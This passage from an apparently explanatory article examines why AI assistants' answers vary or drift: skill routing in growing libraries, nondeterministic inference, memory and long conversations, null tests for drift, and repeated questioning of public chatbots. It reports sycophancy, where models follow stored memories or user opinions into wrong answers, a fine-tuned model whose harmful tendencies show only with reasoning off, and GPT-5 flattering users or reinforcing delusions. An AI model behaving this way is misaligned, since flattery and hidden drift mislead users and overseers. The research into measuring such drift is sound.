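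The program then looks for up to three older skills that people might want for similar requests, even if their descriptions use different words, and adds a short clause listing work that the new skill does not cover. If the new skill's name overlaps with an older one, the program also makes the new name more specific. The added words have to be informative. Clarifying the names of 81 skills recovered 11 requests, whereas adding a meaningless unique ending to the same names lost one.

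With all three edits, the final success rate rose from 36.4% to 76.3%. The effect on old requests is clearer in counts, which follow from the published figures:

| Of 198 requests | Original descriptions | Rewritten descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Right when their skills first became available | 115 | 177 |
| Still right with 731 skills | 53 | 144 |
| Wrong at first, right at the end | 19 | 7 |
| Right at the end | 72 | 151 |
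| Compatibility score | 0.46 | 0.81 |

Substitution fell from 92 missing skills to 13, while crowding fell less, from 83 to 40. A description can distinguish a skill from its nearest relative, but it is harder to keep every loosely relevant skill from being considered.

On requests written for the new skills, the router ranked the right skill first 56.9% of the time with rewritten descriptions and 51.9% with the originals, so the rewriting did not protect old skills by making new ones harder to select. At least in this library, better descriptions eased the conflict between keeping old abilities and gaining new ones.

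Rewriting each new skill also worked better than the alternatives the researchers tried. Rewriting the three most similar old skills whenever a new one was added gave a final success rate of 50.0%, and repeatedly retraining a search model that narrowed the list for the router gave 67.8%. On two other collections of requests, whose libraries grew to nearly 2,000 skills, rewriting each new skill raised final success from 15.6% to 30.0% and from 19.8% to 38.7%, but most requests still failed.

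### The wrong skill or no skill

An experiment in *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this account. Agents were given tasks that each called for one skill, which was installed alone or with 9, 19 or 29 others chosen at random. Success fell visibly from one installed skill to ten, especially for weaker models, and then changed little. When agents failed, they had usually opened no skill. They opened a wrong one in no more than a few percent of runs, mostly when its description was broad, as with one called "software-architecture".

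Yet wrong choices dominate in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, published in January 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, chose from libraries of 5 to 200 invented skills. They were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills and about 20% of the time with 200. The study describes this as a capacity limit like that of human working memory and fits it with a curve:

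accuracy ≈ α / [1 + (N/κ)^γ]

N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. κ was about 92 for GPT-4o-mini and about 84 for GPT-4o. The curve falls gradually, although the study calls the fall a phase transition, which means a sudden change. With the values for GPT-4o-mini, the curve gives an accuracy of roughly 90% at 20 skills, 70% at 50, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200, so a developer who waited for a sudden drop before reorganising the library would have waited too long.

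It is also doubtful that κ measures capacity itself. The invented skills came from 40 categories with five variants each, so a library of 200 had to contain every variant. Similarity therefore rose with library size, and the same study found that similar skills alone cause errors in a library of 20. The study acknowledges that the growing number of easily confused pairs probably explains much of the curve.

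The three experiments disagree less once their designs are side by side:

| Experiment | Skills in the library | What the researchers added | Could the model choose no skill? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 1 to 30 | Random skills | Yes | No skill opened |
| *Skill++* | 27 to 731 | Mostly lookalikes | No | Lookalikes and crowding |
| *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* | 5 to 200 | Variants within 40 categories | No | Wrong skill |

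In *Skill++* the router always returned five skills, and in the January study the model had to reply with the identifier of one, so neither could fail by choosing none. The agents that Han and colleagues tested were working on a task and could continue without choosing a skill. The earlier test with 1,000 irrelevant skills also suggests that this difference matters, since its models found far more of the needed skills when choosing was their only job. The random additions in Han and colleagues' test also gave the agents few tempting wrong choices, and 30 skills are too few to show what happens at 700.

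A growing library can therefore cause both failures, which need different fixes. Clearer descriptions help a router tell two skills apart, but they may do less for an agent that doesn't consider skills at all. When Han and colleagues put the full text of the needed skill into the agent's instructions from the start, models that had often missed it used it much more, but a provider can't do that for hundreds of skills. The January study had the model choose a group of skills first, then a skill within it. With at least 60 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Grouping addresses only wrong choices, since those models had to choose a skill.

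The two failures also feel different to a user. If the help desk agent opens no skill when the factory worker asks for a password link, it relies on general knowledge and may give vague but harmless advice. If it opens the skill for locked accounts, it carries out the wrong procedure while appearing competent.

Agents can also open a skill that a request doesn't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that involved a skill's subject but didn't require its procedure, and found that the models best at using skills tended to be worse at leaving unneeded ones unopened. On the nine tasks where the models' behaviour differed, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 opened unneeded skills most often. A stronger model may therefore miss fewer new skills but still open one unnecessarily for an old request that it used to handle without it.

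### From a test library to a live assistant

These experiments can establish cause, which watching a public chatbot cannot. *Skill++* kept the router and the old skills fixed, so a model update or a rewritten system prompt can't explain why failures spread as it added skills that resembled the old ones. Its comparison with random additions shows that this resemblance caused most of the failures.

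The rates in *Skill++* don't transfer easily to deployed assistants. Its main experiment was a stress test because it used only requests for which every needed skill had at least 20 suitable lookalikes. It also gave each request equal weight, so a company would have to weight the results by its own traffic to estimate how many users an addition would affect.

A routing error also doesn't always spoil the answer. In a separate test with 87 skills and 150 programming requests, rewriting the skill descriptions raised the share of requests for which GPT-5.6 Luna named every needed skill from 33.3% to 77.3%, but the share of its programs that passed their tests rose by only four percentage points. Evidently, general knowledge of programming was enough for the model to write most of the programs it was capable of writing, even without the right skills. It could not work out from general knowledge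 which team unlocks accounts at a particular factory, so a routing error there would probably do more harm.

An agent can open the right skill and still do worse than it would have without one. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which an agent had opened the intended skill with runs of the same tasks without a skill library. Agents that followed the skill's procedure closely completed more of the task than they had without it, but those that followed it only in part did worse. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent opened the intended skill would count both groups as successes.

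The results also depend on the software that manages the model's prompt and tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the intended skill on 32% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and on 65% in OpenAI's Codex. A provider could change how often an assistant uses its skills by replacing that software, without changing the model or the library.

Most of these experiments also made only a single pass through the requests, so they can't separate a lasting loss from an unlucky run. *Skill++* once repeated the same requests with the same library and router, and the success rate moved from 85.9% to 84.8%, a net loss of two requests out of 198. That is a small change in the average, but it could mean that two requests failed and none recovered, or that 20 failed and 18 recovered. In the second case, the assistant would have seemed different to the people who made those 20 requests.

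## How much an unchanged assistant varies, and how to tell noise from change

Anyone who wants to blame an update for a changed answer first needs to know how often the answer changes without one.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model usually draws each token at random, using probabilities that a softmax computes from the tokens' raw scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading tokens. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula, where T is the temperature:

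pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / [exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₂/T) + … + exp(sₙ/T)]

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with raw scores of 2.0 and 1.0. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to 0.88, and at 0.2 it is 0.99. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. With no random draw, the same prompt should always produce the same text.

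Developers can no longer count on being able to change the temperature. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the default temperature of 1. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

Random sampling can change individual results between runs while the average stays almost the same. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 software requirements three times. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for ten of the requirements.

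### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even at temperature zero, most services don't return identical text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces this to the way computers round numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

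A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. To keep the server's processors busy, the software divides long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. Other people's use of the service can therefore affect a user's answer, even though none of their text enters her conversation.

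When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, it got exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against a common alternative explanation, that answers vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The calculation is repeatable if every request in the batch is the same, but an individual user can't arrange that.

The rounding differences are tiny, and they matter only where two tokens have nearly equal scores. But once the model picks a different token, it continues from different text. The lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the lab replaced the routines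 that add up numbers with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Both birthplaces are correct, so that difference is harmless, but other differences are not. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) varied only the load on a server, and the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

Fixing the order slows the software down, because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. The slowdown can be much larger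 for large models spread over several processors. For these, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard mode, and that the equivalent mode in vLLM, a similar program, took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. Their own method, which keeps the fast routines but fixes the choice among them in advance, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a method that fixes the shape of each batch and adds 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's response time.

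By late 2026 vLLM and SGLang both offered identical answers as an option that a server's operator has to switch on. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, labels the feature as beta. SGLang's mode, described in *Deterministic Inference*, can also make random draws repeatable by starting them from a fixed seed. Operators have a reason to leave the option off, because *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a deterministic answer could cut the output of its whole batch by 56%. The guarantee also has limits. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different processor or software version may give different numbers, so a provider that moves a model to new machines could change some answers without changing the model.

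### What repeated runs show

Atil and colleagues measured how much this variation affects accuracy. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs. Runs tended to agree less when answers were longer. When the researchers ran the smaller Llama model on their own machine without the usual speed optimisations, it gave the same results every time, which fits the batching explanation.

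GPT-4o was tested ten times on 100 college mathematics questions, with a few worked examples in the prompt. It was right in all ten runs on 44 questions, in only some runs on another 44, and in none on the remaining 12. Its median accuracy was 69%, a figure that doesn't show this variation. If the 44 unstable questions all had the same chance of a correct answer, about 11 answers would change from right to wrong between two runs of the unchanged model, and about 11 from wrong to right. The model's compatibility score with itself would then be about 0.84. The true score is probably higher, because some of those questions will have been nearly always right or nearly always wrong. But an evaluator who compared one run from before an update with one from after it could easily mistake this variation for damage caused by the update.

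These models are now old. GPT-4o was far steadier on an easier logic task, choosing the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions. The researchers also warn that their program used fixed rules to extract answers, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from formatting.

People who recheck an assistant often retype the question from memory, which adds variation of its own. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, compared exact repeats with prompts reworded using synonyms, and with prompts that included the model's previous answer. She ran each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs:

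| | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 0 | Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 0.7 | Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | 24% | 9% | 99% | 99% |
| Small rewordings | 57% | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Previous answer reused | 20% | 10% | 100% | 97% |

At temperature zero, small rewordings more than doubled the share of distinct answers for both models, while including the previous answer in the prompt made little difference. At temperature 0.7, almost every answer was distinct, but GPT-4o-mini's answers had more words in common when the prompt included the previous answer.

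The percentages make the models look slightly less stable than they were, because even 20 identical answers would score 5%. Llama's 9% amounts to two or three different texts per prompt. Nicholson compared only the words, so the table doesn't show how many of the differences would matter to a reader.

### Memory and long conversations

Repeating a question reveals random variation, but it can miss the effect of a stored memory, which may shift every answer in the same direction. The user may not know the memory exists. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of memory in ChatGPT, a model can save something when the user asks it to or when it infers the information will be useful later.

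Researchers have tested the effect by asking the same factual question with and without a memory in the prompt. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), adding a memory that pointed to a wrong answer lowered accuracy for all three models tested, most sharply for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 56.1% to 40.2%. *Memadapter* (2026) used only memories that were accurate and relevant to the task, and accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been correct without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of those wrong answers followed the memory. This is equivalent to a compatibility score of 0.81, even though the assistant had not been updated. The questions came from collections designed to expose this weakness, so everyday losses are probably much smaller.

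Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, explains much of this, but a stored profile doesn't always make it worse. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested models on philosophy and law questions after the user had stated an opinion. On philosophy, the opinion lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on average without personalisation and by 15 with it. On law, the falls were 15 and 16 points. The stated opinion therefore affected accuracy far more than the profile did. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models, but not in Llama 4 Scout.

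*Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows that a style preference stored in memory can also remove safety information from later answers to unrelated questions. A user who once asked for short replies might conclude that an update had made the assistant careless.

Long conversations can also change a model's answers. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real working sessions, most of them programming, with up to 2,484 user messages each. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy so the question could not influence the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A model typically replied that it had no preferences after the filler, but after the real session it might answer "Python" and explain why.

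The researchers scored how closely each reply kept to an assistant's usual manner, on a scale from 0 to 3. Of the 23 models they tested on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler. The shift usually appeared early and did not build up steadily. Compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary, did not reliably undo it. Across 169 compactions, the average change was −0.03 points. A later test of newer models found a large shift in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6.

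Nearly all the models changed little on simple factual questions, so the main effect is on tone and expressed preferences. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the five language models that graded replies from the full set of sessions disagreed even about its average direction. In a simpler check that needed no grader, the researchers asked for a single computer command with no introduction. After the real session, four older Claude models broke this format more often, while several other companies' models kept to it but wrote much longer replies. A reminder of about 78 tokens largely restored the format. On other formats, an unrelated exchange of similar structure worked just as well as the reminder, so users may find it simpler to start a new conversation.

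### The null test

To tell a real change from this variation, an evaluator can first measure how much the test's result varies when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice before trusting a scale. Kaplan takes two independent samples of answers from one unchanged model, so any difference between them is noise.

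Kaplan tested for changes in a model's general tendencies, such as whether it turns down resources or access that its task doesn't need. He wrote 30 questions, each in six wordings, and had another language model classify the answers. Across 40 unchanged setups, two samples from the same setup typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Two of the 40 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, the number expected by chance.

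He then checked that the test could detect a change when there was one. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, meaning that he trained it further, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, so that the effect of the harmful content would not be confused with the effect of extra training. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with that reasoning switched on and off. The figures are changes in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points:

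| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The version trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged with reasoning on but was 30 points worse with reasoning off. The model's internal activity also changed more as the share of harmful answers grew, so the training had altered the model even where its answers looked the same. In another experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop at 75% from 21 points to 5.

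Kaplan considers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the model's original safety training. Finally, reasoning raises the scores of all versions towards the maximum, which leaves less room for them to differ, but this can explain only part of the gap.

The result matters for updates because a provider can change only the reasoning setting, as OpenAI did by accident with GPT-5.2. A model that passed its tests with long reasoning could then behave differently without new training. But Kaplan induced these changes deliberately in small models and measured tendencies rather than routine answers, so the sizes of the changes are weak evidence of how much an ordinary update alters a help desk assistant's answers.

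A test that finds no change is informative only if the evaluator knows how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan's 30 questions could reliably detect a change of about 3 points with reasoning on, but only about 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off, because the answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Measurements of the unmodified model also varied by up to 3 points between servers. The only comparable published figures Kaplan found were from a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which repeated runs of the same version gave different answers at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

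### Checking a suspected change

Someone who suspects that an assistant has changed can use the same method on a smaller scale.

1. Choose about 40 requests from everyday work, and write down what the user wanted in each case and what would count as a correct answer. Forty different requests are better than ten requests in four wordings, because answers to rewordings of one question tend to change together.
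2. Paste each request, word for word, into a new conversation with memory switched off. Record the date, the model's name and the reasoning setting.
3. Run the whole list twice while the assistant is presumably unchanged, at different times of day so that the load on the server varies. Count the requests whose two answers differ in substance.
4. Run the list twice again after the suspected change, and compare the answers across the two dates.
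5. If people also use the assistant with less reasoning, or none, repeat the test with that setting.

Suppose four answers differ between two runs in October, five differ between two runs in December, and 14 differ between an October run and a December run. Chance probably accounts for four or five of the 14, so the rest need another explanation. If 12 of the 14 are regressions and two are gains, the assistant has very likely become worse at these requests, since chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about 1% of the time. If seven are regressions and seven are gains, accuracy has not changed, but 14 differences are still far more than the four or five between runs of an unchanged assistant.

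Most people become suspicious only after the change, when it is too late to do the October runs. They can use old answers from their chat history in place of one run, and ask the current assistant the same questions twice to estimate the noise. This assumes that the old version varied about as much as the new one. If the provider still offers the old version, testing it directly is better.

A single wrong answer is weak evidence that an assistant has changed. Even if a request has worked ten times in a row, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. If it worked in ten out of ten attempts before and works in six out of ten now, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. At five out of ten, the figure drops to about 3%. Testing 40 requests separately at a 5% threshold would also produce up to two false alarms on average, so it is worth retesting apparent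 changes before reporting them.

If a change persists after retesting, the user can vary the context by asking the question again in her normal account with memory on, in a long conversation, and from a colleague's account. If the answer is wrong only when memory is on, she can look through her saved memories. If it is wrong only in the long conversation, she can start a new one. If it is wrong in all three, either the system or the facts behind the answer have probably changed, and she can check the provider's release log first.

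## Repeated questioning of public chatbots over weeks and months

Several research groups have run this kind of check on a larger scale, asking public chatbots the same questions for weeks or months and comparing the answers by date. They did not control the updates, so they had to infer from the answers when something had changed.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared only two dates. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while OpenAI still offered both versions to programmers. In the paper's first version, one task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The general press covered this result in articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

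All 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argue that GPT-4 could not do the task in either month and that only its usual guess had changed.

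The revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's June score is about what guessing would give. In June, GPT-4 called roughly 99% of the numbers composite, so it got nearly all the composites right and nearly all the primes wrong.

The March score of 84% may not reflect real skill, because a crude rule does equally well. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the test, end in an even digit or a 5, so a model that called those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had prevented this shortcut by leaving out numbers with a factor below 30, which probably explains why the March version did so much worse on their composites. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of its written solutions and found the logic mostly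 sound, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor thought the model listed the possible divisors without doing the divisions.

Both groups agree that GPT-4 had stopped following the prompt's instruction to reason step by step. In March the model complied, and its responses averaged 638 characters. In June it usually gave only the final answer, and the average fell to four characters. The instruction raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made no difference in June.

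Narayanan and Kapoor use the episode to separate a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, strongly affects which capabilities appear in response to a prompt, and companies repeat it regularly. An update can change how a model responds to a prompt without removing the underlying ability. In a programming test, for example, the June version of GPT-4 added text around its code, and the test rejected any answer that would not run as written, even though the code itself may have been no worse. Users can suffer whether a model loses an ability or only changes its behaviour, because the prompts and routines they have worked out may stop working.

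The revised paper includes another task, counting "happy" numbers, where a yes-or-no bias explains less. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Thirteen is happy, because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers were in each of 500 short intervals. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the June version mostly answered "one".

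GPT-3.5 improved on that task, from 30.6% to 48.2%, but it also regressed on many questions. Its final answer changed on 77.2% of the 500 questions and stayed the same on only 114. It had answered 153 correctly in March, so at least 39 correct answers must have changed, and because each question has only one correct answer, they became wrong. The compatibility score was therefore at most 0.75, although some of the losses may have been run-to-run variation.

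Swings this large were not typical even in 2023. *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 standard test sets, some monthly and some daily. It aimed to describe how the answers changed, not to explain why. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts reported in *ChatLog* were below 5%.

### Daily questions during an election

Questioning a model on only two dates can't show whether it changed gradually or overnight. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 forms, such as one beginning with "I am a Democrat", for a total of more than 12,000 prompts.

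The design helps separate changes in a model from changes in the world. Campaign news should not affect the answers to some questions, such as how the election process works, but could affect the answers to others, such as who would win. Eight of the models also had no internet access, so an abrupt change in their answers could not have come from the news.

To compare thousands of free-form answers, the researchers used software that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer to the same question over the whole period. Some changes were gradual, while others were abrupt and lasting. Three abrupt changes stood out, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October.

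Only the October step has a known explanation. The researchers had requested "gpt-4o" without specifying a dated version, and around that time OpenAI switched that name from the May version of the model to the August version. Consistent with this explanation, the step appeared only in GPT-4o's answers.

The September steps are harder to explain. On 3 September the answers of several Claude and GPT models shifted together, while those of Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. The researchers suggest that companies may sometimes adjust their safeguards in response to events. But two competitors would be unlikely to do so on the same day, and the researchers had requested fixed, dated versions of at least two of the Claude models. A change in the study's own querying software could also produce a simultaneous step. The researchers replaced one Perplexity model with another on that date, although nothing shows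 that this affected what the other models received.

The step also changed little of substance. Before it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical answer to a request to predict the vote by gender was that an accurate prediction was not possible. Afterwards, its answers typically began with an apology and were otherwise much the same. Since the change was mainly in wording, most users would have lost nothing.

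The models' answers also fluctuated from day to day at temperature zero, which Cen and colleagues could not explain. The batch effects that Thinking Machines Lab later described are a plausible cause. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search seemed not to show the steps, but Cen and colleagues think this was because they cut responses off after 128 tokens, often before the model had finished answering the question.

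In a longer study, *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed broadly neutral but became more hedged and moved slightly to the right, more on some topics and in some models than in others. The shifts often coincided with new versions, so much of this drift may have come from releases that users could have known about. The questions were based on real changes in regulation, and an answer about a policy can reasonably change when the policy does.

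### Thirty days in the chat window

Cen and colleagues questioned models through the API, which is meant for programmers, because chat services limited the number of questions and personalisation was hard to switch off. Most people use the chat window, where the provider also chooses the system prompt, the tools and sometimes the model. Vasilyev (2026) collected answers through the chat window from 13 September to 12 October 2026 for *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*.

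Vasilyev used five configurations: Mistral's assistant in its "Think" mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, High and Max. He asked each to score 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, stating its confidence and giving a short reason. He ran both lists on every configuration twice a day for 30 days, in new temporary chats, which produced 16,500 judgments.

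The second run each day immediately followed the first, so comparing the two showed how much answers varied without a day's gap. On the presidential actions, same-day runs differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than same-day runs.

This extra difference probably came from the order of the items, although it resembles daily drift. Vasilyev shuffled each list every day and used the same order for both runs that day. The extra difference appeared in every configuration, and one more day of news could hardly change a judgment about something a president did years earlier. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the new order from the effect of a day passing, but a repeat could do so by also shuffling the list between the two runs.

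After that first jump, answers changed slowly. For every configuration except Mistral, the average difference between two runs grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points as the time between them increased from one day to 25. At 25 days, it was 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points by which chatbots from different companies differed on the same day.

Individual answers rarely reversed. Two runs of the same Claude configuration on the same day gave the same action scores with opposite signs less than 1% of the time, and two different configurations did so about 4% of the time. Over the whole month, 94% of the scores for an action were within one point of that action's median. All five configurations also ranked the four administrations in the same order.

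This is good evidence that opinions on well-known subjects were mostly stable, but not that they were right, since models trained on similar material may share the same errors. Answers on other subjects may be less stable. Vasilyev cites an audit in which Makhortykh and colleagues gave three chatbots prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. For up to 53% of the prompts, repeating the prompt word for word in a new chat changed the accuracy of the response.

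### Three changes in one month

Vasilyev found three exceptions to this stability, all of them changes in the services themselves. The table compares each assistant's usual answers with those it gave during the change. Mistral's change lasted until the study ended.

| | Sonnet 5 | Mistral | Opus 5, High | Opus 5, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of action scores, ignoring sign | Little change | 3.20 → 2.50 | 2.80 → 2.04 | 2.89 → 1.97 |
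| Average reform score | 3.67 → 3.41 | 3.80 → 3.16 | 3.80 → 3.47 | 3.85 → 3.08 |
| Share of actions scored zero | 2.1% → 4.6% | – | 0.3% → 8.0% | 2.5% → 14.3% |
| Comment length in characters | 71 → 83 | 31 → 90 (actions) | No change | No change |

Vasilyev detected the Sonnet 5 change by asking the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training material ends. Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026, but on 18–21 and 23–24 September it gave the end of August. On those six days its comments were also longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested and less effective. A model's statement about its own cutoff is unreliable evidence by itself, but here it changed together with the answers, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. The next release, Sonnet 5.5, gave a cutoff of June 2026 when it appeared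 on 28 September, so the change was not an early switch to that model.

To test whether chance could explain the pattern, Vasilyev compared the six days with every other possible choice of six from the 29 days on which Sonnet 5 gave a single cutoff. Fewer than one choice in 10,000 gave as large a difference in comment length. This test treats days as interchangeable, but neighbouring days may resemble each other for other reasons, so the results from 22 September are more convincing. On that day, in the middle of the episode, the model briefly went back to reporting January, and both its comment length and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to normal.

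Mistral's change left some visible signs. On 27 September its incognito mode became "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. According to its release notes, Mistral had been moving accounts to a new version of its assistant in phases since 14 September. Mistral has documented the family of models behind the old Think mode but not the model behind the new one.

The answers changed far more than the menu did. Mistral's average confidence in its action scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before. The new system's answers were also more consistent with each other and closer to those of the other chatbots. Users who wanted cautious judgments might have preferred the new system, but anyone comparing a September score with an October one would have been comparing two different systems.

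The Opus 5 episode appeared only in the model's judgments. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Opus 5 scored more actions as zero at both effort settings, expressed less confidence and used words such as "uncertain" or "contested" about twice as often as on the other days before the next release. Its reported knowledge cutoff did not change, and its comments were no longer than usual. Both settings changed on the same days, so the cause was probably something they shared. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July.

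Vasilyev chose those five days by looking at the results, so testing them against the other days would have been circular. Instead, he compared all the days before 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, with all the days from then on. Eleven of 12 measures still differed significantly, even though the earlier group included four ordinary days. Opus 5 answered at its usual level from the day of the release, and Sonnet 5 returned to normal for that day only. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the release had anything to do with either episode.

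Three of the four models changed within 30 days, and only Gemini Flash showed no identified change. That rate may be unusually high, because the month included two Claude releases and Mistral's migration. The changes would have been hard to notice in ordinary use. A fall of about 0.8 in the average size of a score is obvious across 40 actions and several days. But a person asking about one action might just see a 3 become a 2, which also happens between two runs of an unchanged chatbot.

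### The same name, two months apart

Some model names are meant to point to different versions over time. According to OpenAI's documentation, "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to the version of GPT-5 currently used in ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compares tests run under that name in mid-August and early October 2025. In both rounds, another language model played a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania, in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 then graded the replies for negative behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and positive behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting help.

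In August GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. The August tests came from an existing benchmark, but "chatgpt-4o-latest" behaved about the same in both rounds, which suggests that the reversal came from a change in GPT-5 rather than a difference in procedure.

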